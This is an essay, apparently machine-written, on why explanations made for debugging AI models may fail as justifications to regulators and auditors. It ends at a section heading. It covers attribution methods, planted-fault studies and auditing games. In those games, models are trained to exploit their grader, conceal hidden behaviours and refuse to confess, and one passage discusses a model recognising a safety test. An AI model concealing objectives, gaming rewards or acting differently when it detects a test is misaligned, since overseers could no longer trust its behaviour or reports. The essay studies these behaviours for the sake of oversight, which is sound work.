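# Why Explanations Built for Debugging AI Models May Fail as Justifications to Overseers

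## What explanations of AI models are for and how they are judged

An explanation of an AI model is any account of why the model produced an output or behaves as it does. Engineers want explanations when a model makes mistakes, doctors want them before acting on a computer's diagnosis, and bank customers want them when the bank turns down a loan. The field that develops methods for explaining models is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability, and researchers have not agreed on what the terms mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and others use the words interchangeably.

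A justification is an account meant to show that a decision, or the use of a model, was right or permitted by a standard the recipient can apply. Its usual recipient is an overseer, meaning anyone outside the team that built the model who is entitled to judge it or its decisions, such as a regulator, court, auditor or safety reviewer. The other likely recipient is the affected person, the one the decision is about.

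### Why nobody can simply read a trained model

Engineers write ordinary software from requirements down to code and test the parts as they join them together. If the program misbehaves, there is a line of code behind it that somebody wrote for a reason. Machine learning works differently, as *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes. Developers train a model on a large set of examples, measure how well it performs, such as how many false alarms it gives when looking for tumours in X-rays, and adjust it until they are satisfied with the results. The finished model contains a large number of numerical settings that no person chose individually.

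McDermid and colleagues give two reasons why inspecting a model's internals does not help much. Models are very complex, and the patterns they have learned may not match any feature a person would use, so a model could be hard to interpret even if it were small. For instance, some image classifiers mislabel a picture after someone adds noise that is too faint for a person to see but large in terms of the features the model has learned.

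Even models with a transparent structure can be hard to read, such as a linear formula with very many variables or a decision tree with very many branches, as Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still prefer models designed for human reading wherever these are feasible. For many modern models, including large language models, nobody knows how to build such a version. That leaves post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact for models that their makers did not build to be readable.

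A toy lender escapes all of this. It scores applicants with one line of arithmetic:

score = 2 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 3 × (open loans) + (years at the current address)

The lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has two open loans and has lived at her address for one year scores 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the lender refuses her. Although anyone can read the whole model, the applicant and the engineer who maintains the system need different answers. The engineer wants to know whether it worked as intended, for example whether a duplicate record has turned one loan into two. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what would get her approved.

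### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that takes a model and a case with *d* inputs and returns *d* numbers, one per input. Some methods get these numbers from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. Others, including the common methods LIME and SHAP, perturb the inputs and record what happens to the output. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice the software approximates it.

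The shares also depend on the reference, which is the case or group of cases that the method compares with the current case. When the reference is an imaginary applicant whose values are all zero, the refused applicant's income has a share of +6, her loans −6 and her address +1.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, with one open loan instead of two, the applicant would have scored 4 and received the loan. The usual method is to search for the case closest to the real one, by some measure of distance, that the model would decide differently. Bhatt and colleagues report that it is unclear what the search should minimise, and that the closest case may describe a change nobody could make in practice.

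A circuit is a small part of a neural network's internal connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by altering the part and observing how the model's behaviour changes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a component that a language model is thought to use to compare items while sorting a list. If the claim is right, researchers should be able to tamper with that component and reliably swap two chosen items in the output without changing unrelated behaviour.

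A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. This text may not match the computation that produced the answer, though it is appealing as an explanation because anyone can read it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as this refusal; a global one concerns the model as a whole.

### Four purposes

*Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists three reasons for wanting an explanation: to improve a model, to justify the model and its predictions, and to discover something. Improving a model involves two different jobs, finding a fault and making training go better, so it makes sense to count four reasons.

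In debugging, engineers produce explanations for themselves or close colleagues, then use them to test for a fault and repair it. The fault may be trivial, like a mislabelled column, or it may be a shortcut, as when an image model tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A shortcut may not show up in accuracy figures, because it can raise accuracy. Engineers can tolerate a partly wrong explanation because they can run another experiment.

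When an explanation is meant to improve training, the analyst gives it to whoever chooses the data and the training method. That person changes something, retrains the model and compares the scores. Molnar once entered a competition to forecast water supply. Feature importance scores showed that snow in the surrounding mountains mattered most to his model, so he looked for better snow data, and the forecasts improved.

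Explanations used for scientific discovery are for scientists or other specialists who want to learn more about the world than about the model, and then form a hypothesis or run an experiment. Agronomists have used a model this way to study how fertiliser affects almond yields. A company in the study by Hong and colleagues modelled which users would return to its service, more to learn what was associated with returning than to predict it.

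An exact explanation of a medical model can still be badly misleading about the disease. Molnar's chapter gives the standard example, in which a hospital model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors had in fact treated these patients earlier and more aggressively, but the model had no data on that later treatment.

In justification, the organisation that built or uses the model explains it to an overseer or an affected person. The recipient then approves or blocks the product, assigns liability, contests the decision, or reapplies after reducing a debt. For instance, a company that wants to sell a medical device containing a model has to persuade a regulator that the model works as intended. Unlike in debugging, the giver has a stake in the outcome, and the recipient usually cannot rerun the model to check the explanation. McDermid and colleagues add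 that the technical methods describe how a prediction came about but don't supply good reasons for it, which a justification needs.

Trust is a poor fifth purpose for explanations because bad ones can produce it too, though many practitioners would add it to the list. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) warn in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that a system can become trusted without being trustworthy. They cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of an explanation.

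### Faithfulness, completeness and fit to the audience

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. If the lender told the applicant that her short employment record had lowered her score, the explanation would be unfaithful, because the formula does not include employment. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation includes everything that affected the output. "Your two open loans lowered your score by six points" is faithful but incomplete, because income and address also affected the score. Fit to the audience is how well the recipient can understand the explanation and use it for their purpose. The full formula is as faithful and complete as an explanation of this model can be. It would suit an auditor who wants to recompute a thousand decisions, but many applicants would understand little of it.

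An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is usually necessary but never enough, since a correct explanation, such as "Your score was below 4", may still be too coarse to use. Orgad and colleagues hold that whether people can understand an explanation is independent of whether it is faithful. For example, a data scientist in the study by Hong and colleagues had learned from doctors that they always look at the same five things and had no use for a ranking of 200 features.

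An explanation can also be faithful to a flawed model. Gilpin and colleagues describe a heat map, laid over a cancer scan, that highlights the hospital's name printed on the image. The map accurately shows that the model relies on the name, which is a bad basis for a diagnosis. An engineer would find this explanation very useful for debugging, but a patient who received it as the reason for a diagnosis would be appalled.

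Researchers don't always use these words in the same way. Gilpin and colleagues use "model completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. In work on feature attribution, completeness often means only that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, as +6, −6 and +1 add up to 1.

### Who used explanations in 2020, and who uses them now

Two interview studies from 2020 gave the first broad picture of how organisations used explanations of AI models. Both were published well before chatbots were in general use, so they are best read as a record of practice at that time.

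Bhatt and colleagues drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, whose teams did not use explanation tools; the interviewers asked what they would want from them. The other thirty or so worked at around twenty companies and non-profits, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. The interviewers asked this group which methods their organisations had deployed, and for whom. The main finding was that most deployments served machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models or to check them before release. Feature attribution was the most common method. A table of eight selected deployments lists engineers as the recipients in five, loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three, and affected people in none. Faithfulness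 was the test of a good explanation in only one of the eight. In the three that served non-engineers, the test was completeness, apparently in the adding-up sense.

One firm in the study helped banks explain their credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts checked Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the same features a person would. The firm could also turn the values into sentences for customers, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not yet see these sentences, but the firm hoped they eventually would. That sentence is a useful warning for a risk analyst, but an applicant can't learn from it whether her age should count at all.

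An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, so it used a method that finds the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. The method was slow and kept returning the same anomalous drivers, which made it useless for this purpose. Bhatt and colleagues remark that it might help detect outliers.

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average. They sorted the people around a model into builders, who develop it; breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, who check it against what they know; and consumers, who act on its output. Interviewees wanted explanations to help them validate and improve models, support decisions and discovery, and win trust, often from other departments in the same company. In one example, a bank's representative needed a reason to give a customer whose loan was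 refused, and also wanted to know what would get the loan approved, because representatives have an interest in granting more loans. Seventeen of the interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study's evidence about consumers and auditors comes mostly from people who build models for them.

A more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covered 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each a goal for 58.8 per cent, debugging for 52.9 per cent, and compliance with regulations for 8.8 per cent (three people). Machine learning researchers and practitioners were the most common audience, at 61.8 per cent, and the results have no separate entry for regulators or auditors. Nearly a quarter of respondents had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because the results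 matched expectations. Since 70.6 per cent of respondents were academics, the low figure for compliance may reflect the sample more than company practice.

The same team had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent claimed to include a user study, so researchers check whether explanations suit their audience far less often than they check whether explanations match the model.

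For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees wanted above all for explanations to be faithful and simple, and 73 per cent were dissatisfied with the methods they had.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the 2020 studies in method. It reports 15 interviews at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles to readers. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one participant guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Staff debugged by hand, for example by checking what the system had recommended to a few users. Three organisations had built internal dashboards, partly to show editors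 what the system was doing. Readers played little part in this, and one engineer recalled only one enquiry in the first year, from a student.

So explanations still seem to stay mostly inside the organizations that produce them. But a misplaced news article harms few people, and none of these newer studies repeats the 2020 interviews at lenders or hospitals, where overseers have the most power. The older account of credit firms could well be out of date.

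### A separate specification for each audience

If recipients differ this much, one response is to write down what each of them needs, as Gilpin and colleagues proposed in 2022. They imagine a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car was avoiding a death, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the crash. Their table lists the properties an explanation needs for each audience. In the table, "users" means people, such as doctors, who work with the system's output.

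| Audience and role | Terms it should be in | What it should be correct about | Detail it should include | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (debugging) | Technical, about process and data | The process | Decision trees over process and data | High |
| Users (interaction) | Technical, about the domain | The domain | Features of the decision and the domain | Medium |
| Affected people (confidence) | Their own goals | Their goals | Goals and risks | Low |
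| Regulators (responsibility) | Design and data decisions | Decisions by the system and its developers | Those decisions, with audit trails | High |

Gilpin and colleagues proposed the grades in the last column without running an experiment to set them. The "low" grade for affected people is hard to defend. If the lender gave its applicant a soothing but unfaithful reason, she might spend a year building an employment record that the formula ignores. The grade also seems inconsistent with the same authors' warning about systems that people trust without good cause.

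In 2026, Orgad and colleagues drew up a similar table that does not grade faithfulness. They would give policymakers and auditors "system-level summaries", which provide much less than an audit trail. An auditor with only a summary could not retrace an individual refusal.

The 2022 table gives both developers and regulators a "high" for faithfulness, but the rest of their rows show that developers need an explanation faithful to the computation, while regulators need one that is also faithful to what people decided when they built the system. Even if a feature attribution matched the lender's formula exactly, a regulator reading it would not know who chose to subtract three points for every open loan, or why.

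## How an explanation helps an engineer find a fault

Debugging a model starts when someone notices a surprising output. An engineer gets an explanation of the output, uses it to identify a suspected cause, and tests that cause by changing the input, the training data or the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If it doesn't, she looks for another possible cause and tests again. If it does, she repairs the fault and reruns the case along with many others, because a repair can fail or break something else.

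Suppose the toy lender's refused applicant insists that she has one open loan, not two. The feature attribution gives her loans a share of −6, by far the most damaging of the three inputs, so the engineer checks that input first. The engineer deletes one loan and reruns the formula, and the score rises to the 4 needed for approval. A duplicate record would therefore explain the refusal, so the engineer checks the loan files for one. If there is a duplicate, she corrects the program that imports the records and rescores everyone affected.

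Finding a fault in a language model takes more guesswork. When Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained a short animation script, it usually said that a random-number function returned values from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced the mistake with an automated investigator, itself a language model. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, but the function's arithmetic doesn't use them as the ends of one. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An investigation like this takes up to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

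Sometimes the cause of a fault is in the training data, as it was when early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this fault using natural language autoencoders, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding.

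In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when the team replaced vodka with champagne. The descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as though the model took the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. These examples are the likely cause, but to confirm it, an engineer would have to retrain the model without them and count the language switches again.

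### What a false lead costs

The vodka lead was wrong, and testing it took one edited prompt. Suppose an engineer has 20 leads, of which 5 are right, and each takes an hour to test. After 20 hours she has found five faults, an average of four hours per fault. She has spent 15 hours of her own time on false leads, and nobody outside the team ever needs to hear about them.

If she instead files the same 20 leads as statements of fact about the model, without testing them, the document contains 15 false statements and 5 true ones, and its readers can't tell which are which. The explanations are as accurate as before, but the readers now suffer the consequences of the errors because she skipped the test.

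The average time to find a fault is the time per test divided by the share of leads that are right. If each test takes an hour and an engineer's unaided guesses are right one time in ten, she needs 50 hours to find five faults. Explanations that are right one time in four would cut that to 20 hours. If her own guesses were already right one time in four, the same explanations would save her no time. A fair test of a debugging tool therefore compares the same engineer with and without it, and most of the recent studies make some version of this comparison.

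The arithmetic assumes that the test is quick and reliable. Editing a prompt takes minutes, but retraining a large model to check one suspicion can take far longer than an hour. If the test wrongly confirmed one false lead in ten, the engineer would act on one or two of the 15 and change something that wasn't broken. Finding five faults also doesn't rule out a sixth, because the explanations may have left it out.

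### Planted faults in image models

To test whether an explanation leads people to the right fault, researchers need models with known faults, so they plant them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trying 15 feature attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Each method produces a heat map showing which parts of the image it credits for the output.

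| Planted fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Credit on the background, as it should be |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels on 10 per cent of the training images | Much the same picture as with correct labels |
| Damaged model | Reset a trained network's settings, layer by layer from the top | With several methods, almost no change |
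| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Often much the same picture as from a model trained on clothing |

The maps worked well for one of the four faults, the one with a visible location in the image. An engineer whose data was mislabelled would have learned little from them.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 under three heat-map methods. A model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3, so the maps raised doubts, though some people still recommended it. Testers rejected the model with wrong labels much more firmly (1, 2 and 1), but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise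 a dog, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people judging an unfamiliar subject might not be able to rely on the predictions in this way.

These testers did not have to think of a possible shortcut themselves, because a bamboo forest is easy to notice when a heat map highlights it. In the follow-up *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied shortcuts that the engineer doesn't know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to treat the tag as a sign of age.

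The researchers tested heat maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen. When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and looked at images containing them, the explanations generally revealed the shortcut. Heat maps and concept activation were much worse at revealing the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it. On ordinary images without the planted signal, none of the three methods clearly showed that the model was faulty. Concept activation can only test for concepts the user has already thought of.

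Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, so an engineer who took the highlighting as proof of a fault would sometimes be repairing a sound model.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, compared people who had been warned about possible shortcuts with people who had not. Without the warning, participants gave faulty models a median rating of 3 out of 5 with any type of explanation, and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations lowered the rating by one point, but a 3 is still neutral, and participants who saw the training-image ranking gave sound models a 3 too. Among those who had been warned, only the concept activation group clearly rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

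*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the negative result, using a different way of scoring explanations to conclude that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues had established which models were faulty by adding the tag to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the class that went with the tag. They called a model faulty if the rate was above 85 per cent and sound if it was below 10 per cent. An engineer who already suspects the tag can run that test without a heat map. Engineers need help thinking of the tag in the first place, and these explanations were weakest at providing that help.

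### Hidden behaviours in language models

The usual experiment with language models is an auditing game. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the grading system used in its training and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

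One of the techniques in that game was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can try to label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes teams finding the objective by inspecting those features. But the game also included prompting tricks that don't require access to the model's internals, such as getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. With several techniques and only four teams, the result can't show how much each technique contributed. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

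Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation from scratch any number of times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the model from the 2025 game and gave some of them descriptions of the model's activations. Those agents found the root cause more often than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

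*AuditBench* is much broader. Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B by installing each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, made-up citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers then trained the versions not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. Black-box tools work only through inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or alter the activations. In the table, "helper" means a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the investigator.

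| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reading reports from an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

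No white-box tool matched the best black-box ones. White-box tools did help on the models that were easiest to audit, where their average success rate was 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 for chat alone. On models trained harder against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with no tool. The tools still had individual successes. In one set of runs, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts by chatting, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times by forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper.

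The result for honesty shows that false leads sometimes take substantial effort to rule out. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator used its limited effort to check those confessions. In the example of the 20 leads, this is equivalent to the tool lowering the share that were right.

The scoring also suits debugging better than reporting. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. An engineer can work through ten guesses in an afternoon, but a report to a regulator based on a successful run could contain nine wrong ones.

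Every other tool looks less useful when a model describes itself accurately, and an inaccurate description can mislead the investigator. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, in scenarios such as whether to buy a car. Each case had ten fields of information, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

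When models stated their true rule, asking them worked best, with 81.8 per cent of predictions correct, compared with 79.4 per cent for the best white-box tool and 73.0 per cent for the ten decisions alone. When they stated a false rule, asking them lowered accuracy to 73.1 per cent, from 75.0 per cent for the decisions alone. A gradient-based feature attribution method worked best in that situation, at 78.7 per cent, and did about as well on models with no training in explaining themselves. Sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing tool gave no reliable benefit in any of the three situations.

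The gradient method helped more with finding the relevant fields than a gain of four or five points suggests. On models without explanation training, it raised the investigator's score for naming the right fields from 62 to 78 out of 100. Much of this advantage disappeared when the investigator also had to guess the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended largely on whether a field affected the decision, while scores from most of the other tools depended more on which field it was, whether or not the rule used it. An engineer who followed those other scores would keep checking the same fields.

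All these figures come from planted behaviours, and they depend partly on how the behaviour was planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* tried four white-box techniques on models that had learned the same behaviour through different training methods. Success varied strikingly with the training method and was substantially lower than earlier work would suggest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted racial, gender and age biases in clinical language models. An auditing agent found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. Its success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought, so a high score may mean that the model disclosed the bias itself.

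### Debugging without looking inside

These results give some support to the sceptical view that engineers can find faults from behaviour alone and have gained little from looking inside models. Sceptics object to the tools that read a model's internals, but can still accept explanations reached in other ways. Karvonen's team, for example, reached the explanation "the parameter names mislead it" by editing prompts.

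Shen (2022) argues more generally in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Although his main subject is trust, the reasoning applies quite well to debugging, because an engineer who can run the model as often as she likes can test any suspicion about how it behaves. He concedes that interpretability may need less data, and the *Pando* results support this. With three example decisions instead of ten, the best gradient method's lead over using the decisions alone grew to about ten points, and it shrank as more examples were added.

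The sceptic's most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of these, mostly from real chatbot conversations. They showed an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and the activation descriptions from the Russian case. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this remained true when the researchers changed the predictor and allowed more use of the tools.

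They also suggest why the tools had done better in auditing games. A planted behaviour tends to leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an investigator can look for it. The cause of a natural fault is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, like the word "max". The tools picked up the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the activation descriptions contained an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

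Karvonen and colleagues regard the activation-description work as one of the few public cases in which such a tool supplied the hypothesis for debugging a model. They tested whether the tool was needed to produce those hypotheses by describing four of its case studies to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asking for five guesses. In every case study, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts, and usually in all of them. For the Russian replies, one model achieved this in all ten attempts and the other in six. Three of the four researchers had also helped to create the tool, so this was not a hostile review.

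The test isn't quite conclusive either. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which makes it difficult to describe the faults neutrally. The small number of public cases is also weak evidence, since companies have little reason to publish routine repairs. But the test does help in judging how much a tool's leads are worth. If a language model can include the right cause among three guesses at almost no cost, a white-box tool has to do better than the language model, not just better than an engineer looking at the output.

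Investigating a model from outside is also getting quicker. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had a language model examine medical prediction models, some with planted flaws, only by sending them cases. A typical run took 16 minutes. The language model approximated the models' predictions more closely than a comparison analyst did, with an average error of 0.126 against 0.186 on the log-odds scale that statisticians use for probabilities. Imitating a model's predictions is a useful start on finding a flaw, but it is not the same as finding one.

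On this evidence, the sceptic is right about most white-box tools and most faults that appear in reproducible outputs. Gradient attribution is an exception, at least on small models with simple rules, when examples are scarce or the model gives a false account of itself. Questions that no edit to the prompt can settle are another exception. For instance, Anthropic staff wanted to know whether Claude behaved well in a safety test because it had recognised the test, even though its written reasoning showed no sign of this. In one scenario, Claude declined a chance to blackmail an engineer, and the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it.

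A tool for reading activations has the most to offer when an engineer needs to know what the model had recognised, but nobody can observe that directly to test the tool's explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made indirect checks. They found, for example, that the tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after the team had made the tests more realistic. Yet the same descriptions include false claims at a substantial rate about things anyone can check, such as what the prompt contains. An engineer who acts on one of these descriptions is relying on a claim that hasn't been directly tested, much like someone reading the 20 leads before anyone had spent 20 hours testing them.

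## What training and scientific discovery ask of an explanation

Repairing a fault in one model does not stop the next one from learning it, but developers who know what a model learned during training can change the training. They judge the explanation by whether the new model is better than the old one. Scientists instead judge an explanation by whether it leads them to something true about a disease or the game of chess.

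### From an internal finding to a different training run

Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour late in its training. In one common method, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one answer in each pair as preferred, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The marks don't show why an answer was preferred, so if the preferred answers also happen to contain more bold type or flattery, the model may learn those habits too.

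In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits before training began. They used a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools from the auditing games, to find features more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They treated each difference as a prediction of what the model would learn. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public set of preference data, and compared its answers before and after.

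The predictions for the whole dataset accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58), partly because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. One prediction was that training would make the model less safe, because some of Dolci's preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall. Another correct prediction was that the model would agree more readily with users' speculative physics.

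Once developers know about an unwanted habit, they can intervene in four places.

| Where the change is made | What developers do during training |
|---|---|
| Data | Remove the examples, or the individual words, in which the habit explains the preference |
| Prompt | Add an instruction that asks for the habit, and drop it after training |
| Activations | Push the activations towards the habit, and stop pushing after training |
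| Reward | Subtract points from answers that show the habit |

The second and third changes can help keep the model from acquiring the habit, even though they encourage it during training. A pupil asked to write one essay in rhyme does not conclude that all good essays rhyme. Similarly, if the prompt or the push already accounts for the habit, training is less likely to build it into the model's settings.

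To push activations or subtract points, developers need a number for how strongly an answer shows the habit. Bhalla and colleagues got theirs by collecting pairs of answers to the same prompts, one with the habit and one neutral. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the neutral average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a new answer's activations lie along it, the higher the answer's score. The corrected reward is

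new reward = old reward − λ × habit score

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 3, and another has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ at 0.5, the first drops to 3.5 and the second stays at 4, so training now favours the answer without flattery.

The team tested all four changes by planting habits, including overconfidence, formality and a tendency to bring up goblins. They altered the training data for 5 per cent of prompts at each of two stages. Goblins then appeared in about half of the answers to one set of test prompts. The four changes substantially reduced the planted habits. Removing individual words was less reliable for broad habits such as overconfidence, which have no particular words to remove.

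A single direction leaves out nearly everything about how a model comes to flatter users or mention goblins, including which parts of the network are involved and what triggers the behavior. Developers can accept that because they can train the model and count how often it mentions goblins.

A feature that makes sense to people may still be useless. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a study of language models trained in an environment with several agents, some features that looked helpful were counterproductive when people used them. The study covered one environment and few training runs, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason not to choose features by how sensible their labels sound.

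### Rewarding a model according to its own activations

The reward itself can also come from a model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Checking every claim in a long answer takes a capable model and a web search, which is expensive at the scale of a training run. But a model's activations often carry signs that a claim is doubtful even when the text sounds certain. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, read those signs with probes, which are small classifiers that are each trained to detect one property from a model's activations.

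They worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The method has five steps:

1. Gemma answers the questions, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them against the web.
2. The researchers use these labels to train two monitoring probes. One finds the claims in a text and the other estimates the probability that each claim is false.
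3. When the second probe flags a claim, the researchers ask Gemma, in a separate exchange, to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Gemini grades a sample of the replies. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, learn to predict its grades.
5. Gemma then goes through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, which adjusts its settings to make highly rewarded replies more likely.

The reward in the last step is a product:

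reward = legibility × relevance × the probe's estimate that the reply resolved the error

Because the terms are multiplied, an unreadable reply earns almost nothing even if the probe scores it highly. Computing rewards with probes was also much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

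The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model answering on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full figure also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and using the probes to choose among them. With the monitor and inserted corrections, even the untrained Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31 per cent that the trained model achieved without insertion. The 58 per cent figure therefore applies to a model working under supervision, and someone who downloaded only the trained model should expect a 10 per cent reduction.

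The 10 per cent improvement seems real. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9 per cent of 1,000 blind comparisons. Most standard test scores hardly changed, although the score on one test of general knowledge fell by two points.

These results came from a patchy account of Gemma's errors. With corrections inserted, the monitoring probes caught 56 per cent of the false claims, and 85 per cent of their flags were right. An auditor given that list of errors would miss nearly half of them and would not learn why Gemma had made any of them. For training, it was enough that the probes were right more often than not and took little compute to run many thousands of times.

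### What an overseer loses when developers train on a measure

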